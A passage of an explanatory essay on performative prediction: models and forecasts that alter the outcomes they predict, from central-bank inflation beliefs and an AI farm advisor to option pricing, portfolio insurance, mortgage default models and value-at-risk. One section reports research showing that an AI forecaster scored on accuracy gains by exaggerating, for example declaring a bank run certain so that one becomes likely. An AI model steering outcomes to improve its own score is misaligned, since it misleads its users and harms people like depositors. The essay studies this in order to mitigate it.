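Suppose the streaming service has settled on a forecast of 20, and an analyst wants to know whether 10 would be better. She tests both numbers on the existing records, in which audiences average 20,000 with variance σ² + 100. The error is σ² + 100 for a forecast of 20 and σ² + 200 for a forecast of 10, which also misses the average by 10, so she keeps the old model. But if the service had used the forecast of 10, it would have promoted the films less, and the error would have been σ² + 50.

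Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data found there give no reason to change the model. In general, those data give no information about how another model would perform once people used it.

Economists have a related idea called self-confirming equilibrium, which Thomas Sargent applied to inflation policy. In such an equilibrium, people's beliefs match everything they observe but can be wrong about the results of actions they never take. This condition is stricter than performative stability, which requires only that a model fit its data better than the available alternatives.

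Lucas's example of steady inflation can be adapted to show this. Suppose a central bank keeps inflation near 7 percent, with small random misses, and people expect 7 percent. Output then differs from normal by 0.4 × (inflation − 7) percent. The bank sees slightly higher output in years when inflation is above 7 percent and slightly lower output in years when it is below. It concludes that cutting inflation to 2 percent would permanently lower output by 2 percent, and decides that this loss is too large. The data fit its equation every year. Output would actually return to normal once people expected 2 percent inflation, but the bank will not discover this while it keeps inflation near 7 percent.

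An AI advisor could be accurate in the same misleading way. Suppose it predicts that wheat will earn farmers 500 euros per hectare and lentils 300. Farmers who follow the advice plant wheat and earn about 500 euros, so every forecast that anyone can check is right. If lentils would have earned 700 euros, the advice cost the farmers 200 euros per hectare, but the loss does not appear in their harvest records. To judge the advice, somebody has to find out what lentils would have earned.

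The most direct way to find out what lentils earn is to plant some. A few randomly chosen fields would be enough to show what they earn at today's prices, though not what they would earn if every farmer switched. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe methods that reduce the testing needed. If developers know how much the data can change, at most, when a model changes, they can use one model's results to set a limit on how well similar models could do, and rule out some of those models without trying them on anyone.

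### Forecasters scored on accuracy

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy may also cause trouble if accuracy does not show that a forecast is good. Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, a forecaster expects the best score when she reports her honest probability. If rain has a 30 percent chance, a forecast of 30 percent has the lowest expected squared error. This assumes that the forecast has no effect on the rain.

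When a forecast does affect the outcome, the forecaster can also improve her score by making the outcome more predictable. A comment on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes a conflict between this incentive and the incentive to forecast accurately. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a probability of 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). The honest forecast is 75 percent, because it matches the probability that results from it, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83 percent raises the true probability only to about 77 percent, but the forecaster gains by exaggerating because the expected squared error falls to about 0.183.

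In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at 0 or 100 percent. A fixed point is a forecast that matches the event's probability once the forecast has had its effect. They studied the question partly because some researchers have proposed "oracle" AI systems, which would only make predictions and pursue no goals of their own.

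In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the published probability, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

There are three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table adds two forecasts that are not fixed points.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected squared error |
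|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | about 95% | 0.054 |

A forecaster who cares only about minimizing squared error should announce that a bank run is certain. The announcement makes a run about 95 percent likely, and no other forecast has a lower expected error. She has this incentive even if she doesn't want the bank to fail, because squared error doesn't measure the harm a run causes.

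Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. But when the outcome can move one for one with the forecast and the permitted error is 0.01, their construction must penalize a small error near two-thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near one-half. Such a rule would be impractical for paying a human expert or training a model. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Even where such a rule exists, it rewards the forecaster for choosing either the highest or the lowest fixed point.

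In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. This is about the same error as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. The simulated reactions were simple and linear, so the figure is only a rough guide to how large such errors might be in practice.

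Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the forecaster as if its forecasts had no influence. Developers publish a forecast, observe the resulting probability, and adjust the next forecast to match it, without rewarding the system for changing the outcome. Under suitable conditions, this repeated retraining leads to an honest forecast. Language models already learn by predicting existing text, which their predictions cannot change. The problem would arise if developers also rewarded a model for predicting events that happen after people have read its forecasts.

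Honest forecasts can have very different consequences. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 50 percent leads gradually to 10 percent, while retraining from 70 percent leads to 90 percent. Both final forecasts are correct and have the same expected error, 0.09, so developers who compare them only on accuracy have no reason to prefer the one under which the bank will probably survive. They would have to consider the depositors when choosing the starting forecast.

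## Pricing and default models that altered trading and lending

The bank-run example specified exactly how depositors would react to a forecast. In real markets, researchers have to reconstruct people's reactions from old prices, loan records and interviews, and other things always changed in the same years. The evidence is unusually good for a formula used to price options and a trading strategy derived from it, and good for the statistical models that investors used to predict mortgage defaults.

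### What the Black–Scholes formula assumes

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, the strike price, up to a set date. A put option gives the right to sell. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for valuing these options. Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy", gave its derivation roughly its present form.

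A trader can imitate an option by holding the right mixture of shares and cash. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and will cost either 120 or 80 dollars in a month, and that borrowing is free. A call option with a strike price of 100 dollars will then pay either 20 dollars or nothing. A trader who buys half a share and borrows 40 dollars will end up with the same amounts, because her half share will be worth 60 or 40 dollars and she will owe 40. This costs her 10 dollars of her own money, so the option should cost 10 dollars too, however likely the share is to rise. If it cost 13, she could sell the option, buy the imitation and keep 3 dollars without any risk.

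Black, Scholes and Merton applied this reasoning to prices that move continuously, so the trader must keep adjusting her mixture. To make the imitation exact, they assumed that trading costs nothing, that everyone can borrow and lend at the same interest rate, and that no trade is large enough to move the price. They also assumed that price changes are random and follow a bell curve, on which extreme moves are very rare.

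A trader can look up or measure fairly directly every input to the formula except volatility, the typical size of the share's price changes. But she can work out volatility from the option's price. In the example, a call that costs 10 dollars corresponds to moves of 20 dollars up or down, and one that costs 7.50 dollars corresponds to moves of 15. Traders call this figure the option's implied volatility. If the formula is right, all options on the same share should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike price.

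### Chicago, 1973 to 1987

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first exchange devoted to options, opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader who had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices, found that calls were selling for 30 to 40 percent more than the formula's values. According to MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, he rang Scholes in a panic and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked the figures and convinced him that the market's prices were too high. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money so he could sell options.

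Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for a technique called spreading, in which a trader found two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one. If one option implied moves of 15 dollars and the other implied moves of 20 dollars, buying the first would push its price up and selling the second would push its price down. Traders who did this for profit were therefore also removing the differences that the formula ruled out. In 1975, according to the SEC Historical Society, the exchange adopted the formula for its computerised price reporting.

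The economist Mark Rubinstein tested the formula on the exchange's own transaction records. Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) describes the formula's fit as only approximate at first, rapidly improving during the 1970s, and good by the standards of social science for 1976 to 1978. The fit was better still for options on share indexes, which exchanges introduced in the early 1980s. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo had already argued in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to profit from price discrepancies, not because it discovered an existing pattern.

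MacKenzie describes such effects as performativity. The philosopher J. L. Austin had called an utterance performative if saying it does something, such as "I apologise". In MacKenzie's broadest sense, economics is performative whenever people use it in economic life. He calls the effect Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when using a model makes the economy more like the model, and counterperformativity when it makes the economy less like the model.

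Barnesian performativity resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy, but MacKenzie avoids that term partly because it suggests that an arbitrary belief could make itself true. If Black and Scholes had mistakenly published values twice as high, people who bought at those prices would have lost money steadily, and the formula would not have lasted. He also notes that a model built into software or trading routines can affect prices even if traders doubt it or have never heard of it.

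### Did the exchange lower prices, or the formula?

The new exchange could have brought prices down even without the formula. Before 1973, brokers sold options with varying terms that customers found hard to compare, so sellers faced little competition. The exchange standardised the contracts and let professionals compete to buy and sell them.

Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, examined when option prices fell by comparing the implied volatility of options on McDonald's shares from 1971 to 1990 with how much the shares had been moving. Implied volatility exceeded the shares' past volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards. The gap shrank soon after the opening, and he saw no sign of a decline before it.

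Mixon doubts that easier trading in itself explains the drop, because other research had found that illiquid options sell for less. He thinks the exchange mattered because it let more people sell options. In the 1870s, a few wealthy people sold them through brokers, and small speculators could only buy. He estimates that options on a share with a volatility of 30 percent were priced in the 1870s as if its volatility were 54 percent, compared with 36 percent on modern exchanges.

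Mixon's before-and-after comparison covers a single company. Its timing is also weak evidence for separating the effects of the exchange and the formula, which arrived in the same year, since Gladstein was using the formula on the exchange's first day. Mixon accepts that Barnesian performativity occurred. Still, the exchange is probably the better explanation for the general fall in option prices. Spreading is a better explanation for the agreement between options with different strike prices, because competition among sellers could make every option cheaper without making their implied volatilities equal. That agreement was also rougher than the formula required. For individual shares, implied volatility tended to rise with the strike price in some periods of the 1970s and 1980s and to fall with it in others.

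### How portfolio insurance imitates a put

In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could use the reasoning behind the formula to protect themselves against a falling market. A fund can insure its shares by buying put options, but these are expensive, so Leland proposed that the fund imitate a put by trading. The most convenient way was to use index futures, contracts whose value rises and falls with a share index. A fund that sells futures gains on them when the market falls, which offsets the losses on its shares.

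Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares that follow an index now at 100. The index moves up or down by 10 points each month for two months, and interest is zero. The fund first sells enough futures to cover half of its shares. If the index falls to 90, the fund sells futures to cover the other half, and from then on it neither gains nor loses. If the index rises to 110, the fund buys back the futures it sold and is fully exposed to the market.

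| Path of the index | Value without insurance ($ million) | Value with insurance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 120 | 120 | 115 |
| 100, 110, 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 100, 90, 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 100, 90, 80 | 80 | 95 |

The fund cannot end up with less than 95 million dollars. It would get the same results by buying a put with a strike price of 100 for 5 million dollars. It pays for its protection by selling after prices fall and buying after they rise, instead of buying an option at the start. In a real market, the cost depends on how much prices swing, so the strategy costs less than a put if prices swing less than option prices imply.

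This works only if the fund can sell at 90. One fund usually can, because its order is tiny compared with the market. But if many funds have to sell when the index reaches 90, there may be no buyers until 80. Each fund then stays half exposed through a 20-point fall and is left with 90 million dollars, 5 million less than the supposed minimum.

Their selling can also deepen the fall. Suppose each one-point drop makes insured funds sell enough to push the index down another half point. Bad news that would have lowered the index by 10 points then causes further drops of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, for a total fall of 20 points. If fewer funds used the strategy and their selling added only a hundredth of a point, the total would be about 10.1. The strategy assumes that trades do not move prices, which is false when many funds use it. The danger is easy to miss because the assumption is nearly true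 for each fund alone.

### October 1987

Share prices boomed in the 1980s, and many institutions bought portfolio insurance to protect their gains. A member of the official inquiry into the 1987 crash recalls in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that the inquiry found $60 billion to $90 billion of shares managed this way.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, its worst day ever. The S&P 500 index fell about 20 percent, and the S&P 500 futures that portfolio insurers mostly used fell 29 percent. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein estimated that, under the formula's standard assumptions, the probability of such a fall in the futures was 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The futures trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that making all the sales the strategy required would drive prices to zero.

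The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, spent two months studying the crash. It attributed much of the selling to a small number of large institutions. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported its conclusion that portfolio insurers had made the crash more severe directly, through their own sales. They had also done so indirectly, because selling by them and a few mutual funds encouraged other institutions that traded aggressively to sell as well.

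Some explanations of the crash involve a cascade in which insurers sell futures, making them cheap compared with the shares in the index. Traders called index arbitrageurs then buy the futures and sell the shares, which lowers share prices and forces the insurers to sell again. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC 1988), which regulates American futures markets, doubted this account because it relied on assumptions that might not match how people actually traded. The CFTC thought the theory described, at most, a brief adjustment between futures and share prices that resulted from the general fall and did not cause it.

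Ruder (1988), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took a position between the two. He attributed the first decline to changed views of the economy, and most of the free fall in the last hour to panic selling and a lack of buyers. But he thought rapid selling by institutions had made the fall faster and worse. In *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), the GAO, Congress's audit office, blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. Share prices also fell sharply that month in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance.

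The futures fell 9 points more than the index, which suggests that selling was heaviest in the market that portfolio insurers used. This is evidence that the insurers pushed down futures prices, but it doesn't show how far they pushed down share prices. MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how much portfolio insurance contributed to the fall.

The crash also ended the good fit between option prices and the formula. Since then, puts that protect against a large fall have cost more, relative to other options, than the formula implies. A plot of implied volatility against strike price now has a slope, known as the skew, where the formula predicts a flat line. It would be odd for traders to have abandoned the formula if it were simply the correct way to price options and they had taken a few years to learn it.

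To the extent that insurers' selling worsened the crash, a practice based on the formula undermined the formula's own assumptions, which MacKenzie and Bamford call counterperformativity. But the skew alone does not show that this happened. Traders who had just lived through a 20 percent fall had good reason to charge more for protection against another, whatever had caused the first.

People can also use a model in the hope of making it wrong. In 1999 and 2000, MacKenzie found that the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees every trade on American options exchanges, was using a model in which extreme price moves are far more common than under a bell curve. The corporation requires deposits to cover traders' possible losses, and it had adopted this model to make such moves less likely. MacKenzie and Bamford call this deliberate counterperformativity.

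### Default models and the sale of mortgages

A lender that keeps a mortgage until the borrower repays it bears the loss if the borrower defaults. In the years before 2007, American lenders sold more and more of their riskier mortgages, known as subprime loans, to be bundled into securities for investors, a practice called securitisation. The investors, who never met the borrowers, estimated each loan's chance of default from a few reported facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, using statistical models fitted to earlier loans.

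A loan officer who talks to a borrower can learn much more, such as how secure the borrower's job is and whether large expenses are coming. Economists call this soft information. Collecting it takes time, and a lender has little reason to do so if it will sell the loan at a price that depends only on the reported facts.

Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for similar loans. Fifty have secure jobs and a 4 percent chance of default, and fifty have insecure jobs and a 20 percent chance. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns down 40 of the people with insecure jobs. It makes 60 loans and can expect 4 defaults, so a model fitted to its records will predict a default rate of 6.7 percent for people with this score. If the lender starts selling its loans, stops interviewing and approves everyone, it can expect 12 defaults in 100 loans, but the model will still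 predict 6.7 percent. The applicants are as likely to repay as before, but the model was fitted to loans that had passed an interview, and its data did not record that screening.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, looked for this effect in securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, and describe it as an instance of the Lucas critique. As securitisation grew, lenders came to set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors, ignoring other information relevant to the risk. The interest rate also became a worse predictor of default, as one would expect if it no longer reflected the lender's private information.

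Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from a period of low securitisation and applied it to loans from a period of high securitisation. The model predicted too few defaults. According to the 2009 version of their paper, it systematically underpredicted defaults among borrowers about whom soft information is most valuable, namely those with low credit scores, little documentation or large loans relative to the value of the house.

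Falling house prices are an alternative explanation, because a borrower who owes more than the house is worth cannot repay the loan by selling it. But lenders set the initial interest rate when they make the loan, so a later fall in house prices cannot explain why those rates came to depend only on reported facts. The errors for borrowers with large loans relative to the value of their houses fit both explanations, because these borrowers are the first to owe more than the house is worth when prices fall. The errors for borrowers with little documentation are harder to attribute to house prices, since missing paperwork does not lower a house's value.

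The number of unexpected defaults caused by the change in lending is harder to estimate. A model that Xudong An and colleagues fitted to subprime loans made in 2003 underpredicted defaults on loans made in 2006 by roughly 40 percent. The later borrowers soon faced falling house prices, so that figure probably reflects both the price falls and the change in lending. Default models have also failed in periods when private securitisation hardly existed, so lenders' incentives cannot explain every such failure.

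The models' users helped to change lending. Statistical default models made it practical to price thousands of loans that no investor had examined. If investors had refused to buy loans without a record of the interview, lenders would have had a reason to keep interviewing borrowers. But securitisation also grew for other reasons, and lenders might have become careless under any system that let them pass on their losses.

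Bankers who built mortgage securities manipulated rating models on purpose. Rating agencies, which grade securities by their risk, let these bankers download the models as software. The bankers could then try different mixtures of loans until they found the one that paid the most interest and still earned a high rating. Riskier loans pay more interest, so in practice they were searching for the riskiest mixture that would pass. The rating had become a target, as in Goodhart's law, and the quality of the loans behind a given rating fell.

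In 2006 Standard & Poor's had a model for rating securities built from other mortgage securities. Default rates on the subprime mortgage securities involved turned out to be around a hundred times what the model assumed. MacKenzie and Bamford consider the assumptions defensible given earlier experience and argue that gaming undermined them. Gaming probably explains only part of such a large error, because house prices were falling across the country by the time the losses appeared.

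## Value-at-risk and forced selling by many banks at once

Besides mortgage securities, large banks held shares, bonds, currencies and options, and their managers wanted a single figure for how much all of these combined might lose. Value-at-risk (VaR) became the usual figure. Banks and regulators also used it to limit what a bank could hold, so a rise in VaR could force a bank to sell. If many banks had to sell at once, prices could fall further than the banks' models had predicted.

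### What VaR measures

A bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is the smallest amount V for which the chance of losing more than V in a day is at most 1 percent. If V is 10 million dollars, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how large those losses could be. Danielsson (2001) points out in *The Emperor has no Clothes* that a bank with a VaR of 1 million dollars might have a largest possible loss of 1.1 million or of 100 million.

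Many banks estimate VaR by historical simulation. They calculate what their current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, and rank the results. If five losses are bigger than 10 million dollars and the next largest is 10 million, VaR is 10 million. The method assumes that tomorrow will resemble a day picked at random from the last 500.

Large banks began using VaR in the early 1990s. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, tracked what banks and securities firms disclosed. The share of these firms that reported VaR rose from 5 percent in 1993 to 98 percent in 2001 (Jorion 2007, *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*). Banks also used VaR to limit how much risk their traders could take.

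Regulators adopted the measure too. Their older capital rules ignored hedges, according to the Bank of England's *Testing value at risk approaches to capital adequacy*, so offsetting positions did not reduce the equity a bank needed. From January 1998 the Basel Committee let banks use their own VaR models. The rules required a ten-day VaR at the 99 percent level, based on at least a year of data, which banks could calculate by multiplying their one-day VaR by the square root of 10. A bank needed equity of at least three times the average of this VaR over the last 60 trading days. With a steady one-day VaR of 10 million dollars, the ten-day figure is about 32 million and the requirement about 95 million. If losses exceeded VaR on more than four days in a year, the regulator could raise the multiplier from three towards four. Banks also had to use the same VaR forecasts in their own decisions.

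### Why a risk forecaster is not a meteorologist

Danielsson argued that most risk models treat price movements like the weather, as something the forecaster observes but does not affect. This assumption is reasonable if traders are so numerous and varied that their trades largely cancel out, and he thought it fairly harmless in calm periods or when few people use risk models. In a crisis, though, many traders want to sell the same risky assets. If they have also set their limits with similar models, even more of them will sell at once, and prices will stop behaving as they did in the data used to build the models.

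Danielsson stated a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." In the broader version he published in 2000 under the same title, the model breaks down "when used for its intended purpose". The narrower claim is easier to defend because a regulator gives many banks the same rule, while a model that one bank uses for its own planning may affect nobody else. But in 2000 he also conceded that regulation might not make banks behave alike, since each bank built its own model.

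Danielsson compared risk models to the Keynesian models that Lucas attacked, because both rely on equations that are assumed to stay the same when people use them. A VaR estimated from years when few banks had VaR limits may be wrong once the limits are widespread. The comparison is inexact because Lucas's households respond to a policymaker's rule, whereas banks with VaR limits respond partly to each other's sales.

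### How VaR limits can force sales

Suppose a bank must keep its equity, the value of its assets minus its debts, at least equal to its VaR. It has equity of 10 million dollars and a VaR of 5 percent of its assets, so it can hold up to 200 million in assets. After turbulent weeks, its measured VaR rises to 6.25 percent. The same equity now supports only 160 million (10/0.0625), so the bank has to sell 40 million of assets.

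One bank could do this with little effect on prices. But suppose many banks are in the same position, and their sales lower prices by 1 percent before this bank has sold anything. It loses 2 million, which leaves it with assets of 198 million and equity of 8 million. At a VaR of 6.25 percent, it may hold only 128 million in assets. It now has to sell 70 million instead of 40 million, solely because the other banks sold.

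In the next round, these larger sales lower prices again and the banks lose more equity. The data they use to estimate VaR now include the earlier fall in prices, so measured risk also rises. Each bank has less equity and needs more of it for every dollar of assets. The selling continues until the banks have shrunk enough or other investors find the assets cheap enough to buy.

The same loop can run upwards. If markets are calm and VaR falls to 4 percent, equity of 10 million supports 250 million of assets. The banks buy, prices rise, and their profits add to their equity.

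The loop is weaker if banks hold different positions. A bank that has bet on falling prices reduces its risk by buying, so it can trade with a bank that needs to sell. Investors without VaR limits can also buy if they have cash, and Danielsson cites theoretical work in which unregulated institutions such as hedge funds are essential for preventing a general crisis. If the bank averages its VaR over several months, it can spread its sales over those months, and it may not need to complete them if the turbulence ends early. Spare equity also reduces forced selling. With 13 million dollars of equity instead of 10 million, the bank could have kept all 200 million of its assets when VaR first rose.

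### Endogenous risk

Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin coined the term "endogenous risk" for risk that comes from the reactions of market participants rather than from events outside the market. In a column that the blogger Yves reposted in *The myth of the riskometer*, Danielsson argues that the financial system changes once people use a financial model, whereas nature does not generally react to an engineer.

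In *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012) modelled such a market mathematically and solved for volatility and leverage, which is a bank's assets divided by its equity. The two depend on each other, because banks can hold more when prices are steady, and how steady prices are depends partly on how much banks have to trade. The solution is a kind of fixed point, like the pollster's correct forecast in the earlier example, because the banks expect a certain amount of volatility and their trading helps to produce it.

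The more leverage a bank has, the more it has to sell after a loss. The bank with assets of 200 million and equity of 10 million has leverage of 20. If prices fall by 1 percent, it has to sell 38 million of assets, or 19 percent of its original assets, to bring its leverage back to 20. A bank with the same assets but equity of 40 million has leverage of 5, and after the same fall it has to sell only 8 million, or 4 percent. Because calm years lower VaR and so allow higher leverage, forced sales could be largest when measured risk has been lowest.

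The theory may also explain why markets are more volatile after prices fall than after they rise. Falling prices reduce the banks' equity, so the banks have to trade more in response to the next piece of news. Danielsson and colleagues link this to the "leverage effect", a similar pattern that Fischer Black had described in individual companies' shares. The same mechanism could help explain the skew in option prices since 1987, but so could traders' memories of that year's crash.

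### The 1998 crisis

In August 1998 the Russian government defaulted on its debt, and soon afterwards Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, nearly went bankrupt. Danielsson reports that the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, which pushed many institutions over their risk limits. If VaR had risen in proportion, the bank in the example would have had to shrink from 200 million dollars to 80 million. Investors generally moved from volatile assets to stable ones, which made prices move more and assets hard to sell. Danielsson concludes that VaR limits led banks to trade alike and made the crisis worse. He compares this to the effect of portfolio insurance in 1987.

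In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, Jorion replied that the new capital rules could not have caused panic selling because they worked too slowly. Under the 60-day average, if a bank's VaR doubled overnight and stayed there, its capital requirement would be only 1.7 percent higher after one day and a third higher after 20 trading days. VaR would also rise gradually, because the rules required at least a year of data. Commercial banks also had far more capital than the rules required, and the rules did not apply to investment banks or hedge funds.

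Jorion also doubted that banks held similar positions. He cited research by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien on the daily trading revenues of six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. If the banks had held nearly the same assets, their revenues would have risen and fallen together, with a correlation close to 1. The average correlation was 0.12 (0.17 in Jorion's later paper), and it roughly doubled over five-day periods.

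These arguments are strong against the claim that the capital rules forced banks to sell in 1998, but weaker against the claim that banks' own VaR limits did. A trading desk over its internal limit may have to cut its positions the same day, even if the capital requirement moves slowly and the bank as a whole has plenty of spare capital. An average correlation over 27 months could also hide a few weeks in which the banks lost money together, and most of the days on which the six banks' losses exceeded VaR fell between August and October 1998.

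But only one of the six banks had more than three such days over the whole period, although each was expected to have five. The banks' VaR figures were therefore cautious on average, even though the data included a crisis. Danielsson himself notes that a sensible bank would reduce its risk in a crisis even without regulation. To show that VaR made things worse, researchers would need to know how much the banks would have sold without it.

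### Losses beyond VaR in 2007 and 2008

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was a much harder test. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, used daily figures that five large, unnamed American banks had given to the Federal Reserve. The study does not give the exact end date of the data. From June 2007, losses exceeded the 99 percent VaR on 2.7 to 4 percent of days at three banks, and on 5 and 10 percent of days at the other two. In a year of 250 trading days, 10 percent is 25 days instead of the expected two or three.

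Before June 2007, the same banks had hardly ever lost more than their VaR. Their average VaR in that period was roughly twice the loss they exceeded on 1 percent of days, partly because they counted fees and interest in daily revenue but left them out of VaR. Over the whole period, four of the five banks had close to the number of losses greater than VaR that the 99 percent level implies, but almost all of those losses came in the crisis, when the banks most needed an accurate figure.

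VaR rose slowly during the crisis. The banks calculated it from one to five years of past data, about three on average, so calm days outnumbered turbulent ones for a long time. Campbell reports in *The risk of value-at-risk* that VaR at the world's leading banks rose most sharply in the last quarter of 2008, well over a year after the crisis began. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* that VaR was too high again after the crisis, as one would expect if the data still included the turbulent days.

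The slow rise in VaR fits poorly with the theory of forced selling. VaR at the five banks rose together, as the theory requires, but O'Brien and Szerszen found that this was because the banks' figures were all adjusting over months, not because they were all reacting immediately to the market. They doubted that such slow changes could produce strong feedback.

### Did banks shrink because VaR rose?

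*Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) provides the best evidence that VaR and bank size are connected. If a bank always keeps its equity equal to its VaR, its leverage is 1 divided by its VaR per dollar of assets. A VaR of 5 percent of assets gives leverage of 20, and 6.25 percent gives 16. Adrian and Shin compared this rule with the reports of eight large American banks and securities firms.

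During the crisis, VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five times its usual variation, and between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, leverage fell by more than five times its own usual variation. The ratio of VaR to equity hardly changed, as the rule predicts. Individual firms fit the rule less closely. Among the five Wall Street investment banks, a 10 percent rise in VaR per dollar of assets went with leverage about 4 percent lower, compared with the roughly 9 percent the rule predicts.

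The figures do not show that the rise in VaR made the banks shrink, because total assets appear in both measures and a bank that shrinks for any reason can produce the same pattern. Suppose the bank in the example has assets of 200 million dollars and both VaR and equity of 10 million. Its lenders withdraw 40 million, which it repays by selling assets at their full price. If its reported VaR has not yet changed, VaR per dollar of assets rises from 5 to 6.25 percent and leverage falls from 20 to 16. These numbers fit the rule exactly, although the bank shrank because its lenders withdrew money.

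The timing also suggests that something faster than VaR was involved. Adrian and Shin report that volatility implied by option prices peaked in December 2008, but VaR per dollar of assets did not peak until June 2009, after leverage had dropped steeply.

In Adrian and Shin's explanation, a bank with little of its own money at stake has a reason to choose assets that are too risky, because its lenders bear most of the loss if things go badly. The lenders therefore limit how much it can borrow for each dollar of equity. Adrian and Shin show that, under fairly general conditions, the best limit keeps the bank's chance of failure constant, which is the same as the VaR rule. Banks might therefore have had to sell in 2008 even if nobody had ever calculated VaR. In that case the selling would still be endogenous risk, but the model's use would not have caused it.

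### Was VaR simply inaccurate?

VaR can also understate losses because the model is poor. In his 2001 paper, Danielsson tested four common methods on daily prices from 1990 to 1999. He divided the number of days on which losses exceeded VaR by the number expected, so a perfect forecast would score 1. For one widely used type of model, which lets volatility change over time but assumes a bell curve, he reported ratios from 0.37 for American government bonds to 2.18 for Hong Kong shares. His table also has a ratio of 2.25, for Microsoft shares. A ratio of 2.18 means that losses exceeded VaR on about 22 days in 1,000 instead of the expected 10.

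The data include the crises of 1997 and 1998, when forced selling may have added to the losses. But forced selling cannot explain why the model gave a ratio of 1.46 for an American share index when fitted to 300 days of past data and 0.91 when fitted to 2,000 days. Both ratios came from the same losses in the same decade, so the difference comes from the method. In *Blame the models*, Danielsson (2008) found that common models gave very inconsistent forecasts even in what may be the easiest case. In the column that Yves reposted, he put the accuracy of VaR for IBM shares at about plus or minus 30 percent.

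The ratios for the five banks in the crisis were worse, at 2.7 to 10. This still does not prove that forced selling was responsible, because a model based on several years of mostly calm data will fail after any sudden rise in volatility, whatever the cause. O'Brien and Szerszen tested this by recalculating VaR with a model that reacts quickly to recent volatility. Losses during the crisis still exceeded the recalculated VaR too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own figures, and the days when they did no longer came in clusters. Slow updating therefore explains at least part of the failure.

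However, the faster model's good record comes from a market in which no bank was trading on it. If every bank had used it to set limits, those limits would have tightened sooner in 2007, and the banks might have sold more and pushed prices down further. A slow VaR model is less accurate in a crisis but also less likely to make banks sell together, so a model that is more accurate on past data could also strengthen the feedback between selling and falling prices.

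Some banks seem to have preferred VaR figures that changed slowly, for practical reasons. Danielsson found that VaR forecasts often doubled from one day to the next and then fell back, and he heard that many firms smoothed them informally, for example by updating part of the model only every three months. Models that respond faster can also react oddly to price rises. After the Hong Kong market crashed in late 1997, it rebounded by 18 percent in a day, and the rebound caused larger swings in the model's VaR than the crash had. A bank that followed the model strictly might have had to sell because prices had gone up.

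To distinguish the effects of forced selling from those of an inaccurate model, researchers would need to know what each bank held and how close it was to its VaR limits. Suppose two bonds carry the same risk, but banks near their limits own most of the first, while pension funds without such limits own most of the second. An inaccurate model would understate the losses on both. Forced selling would make the first bond fall further, and its price should recover after the banks finished selling, because the extra fall didn't come from bad news about the borrower. Banks with spare equity should also sell less than banks without it.

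A researcher could also study days on which VaR changes even though the market hasn't. In historical simulation with 500 days of data, a very bad day drops out of the data after 500 trading days, and VaR may fall as a result. If banks regularly bought more just after such dates than banks whose data covered a different period, that would be good evidence that VaR itself affects what they hold. Supervisors could run such tests more easily than outsiders, since banks keep their positions confidential.

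### Expected shortfall and the Basel rules

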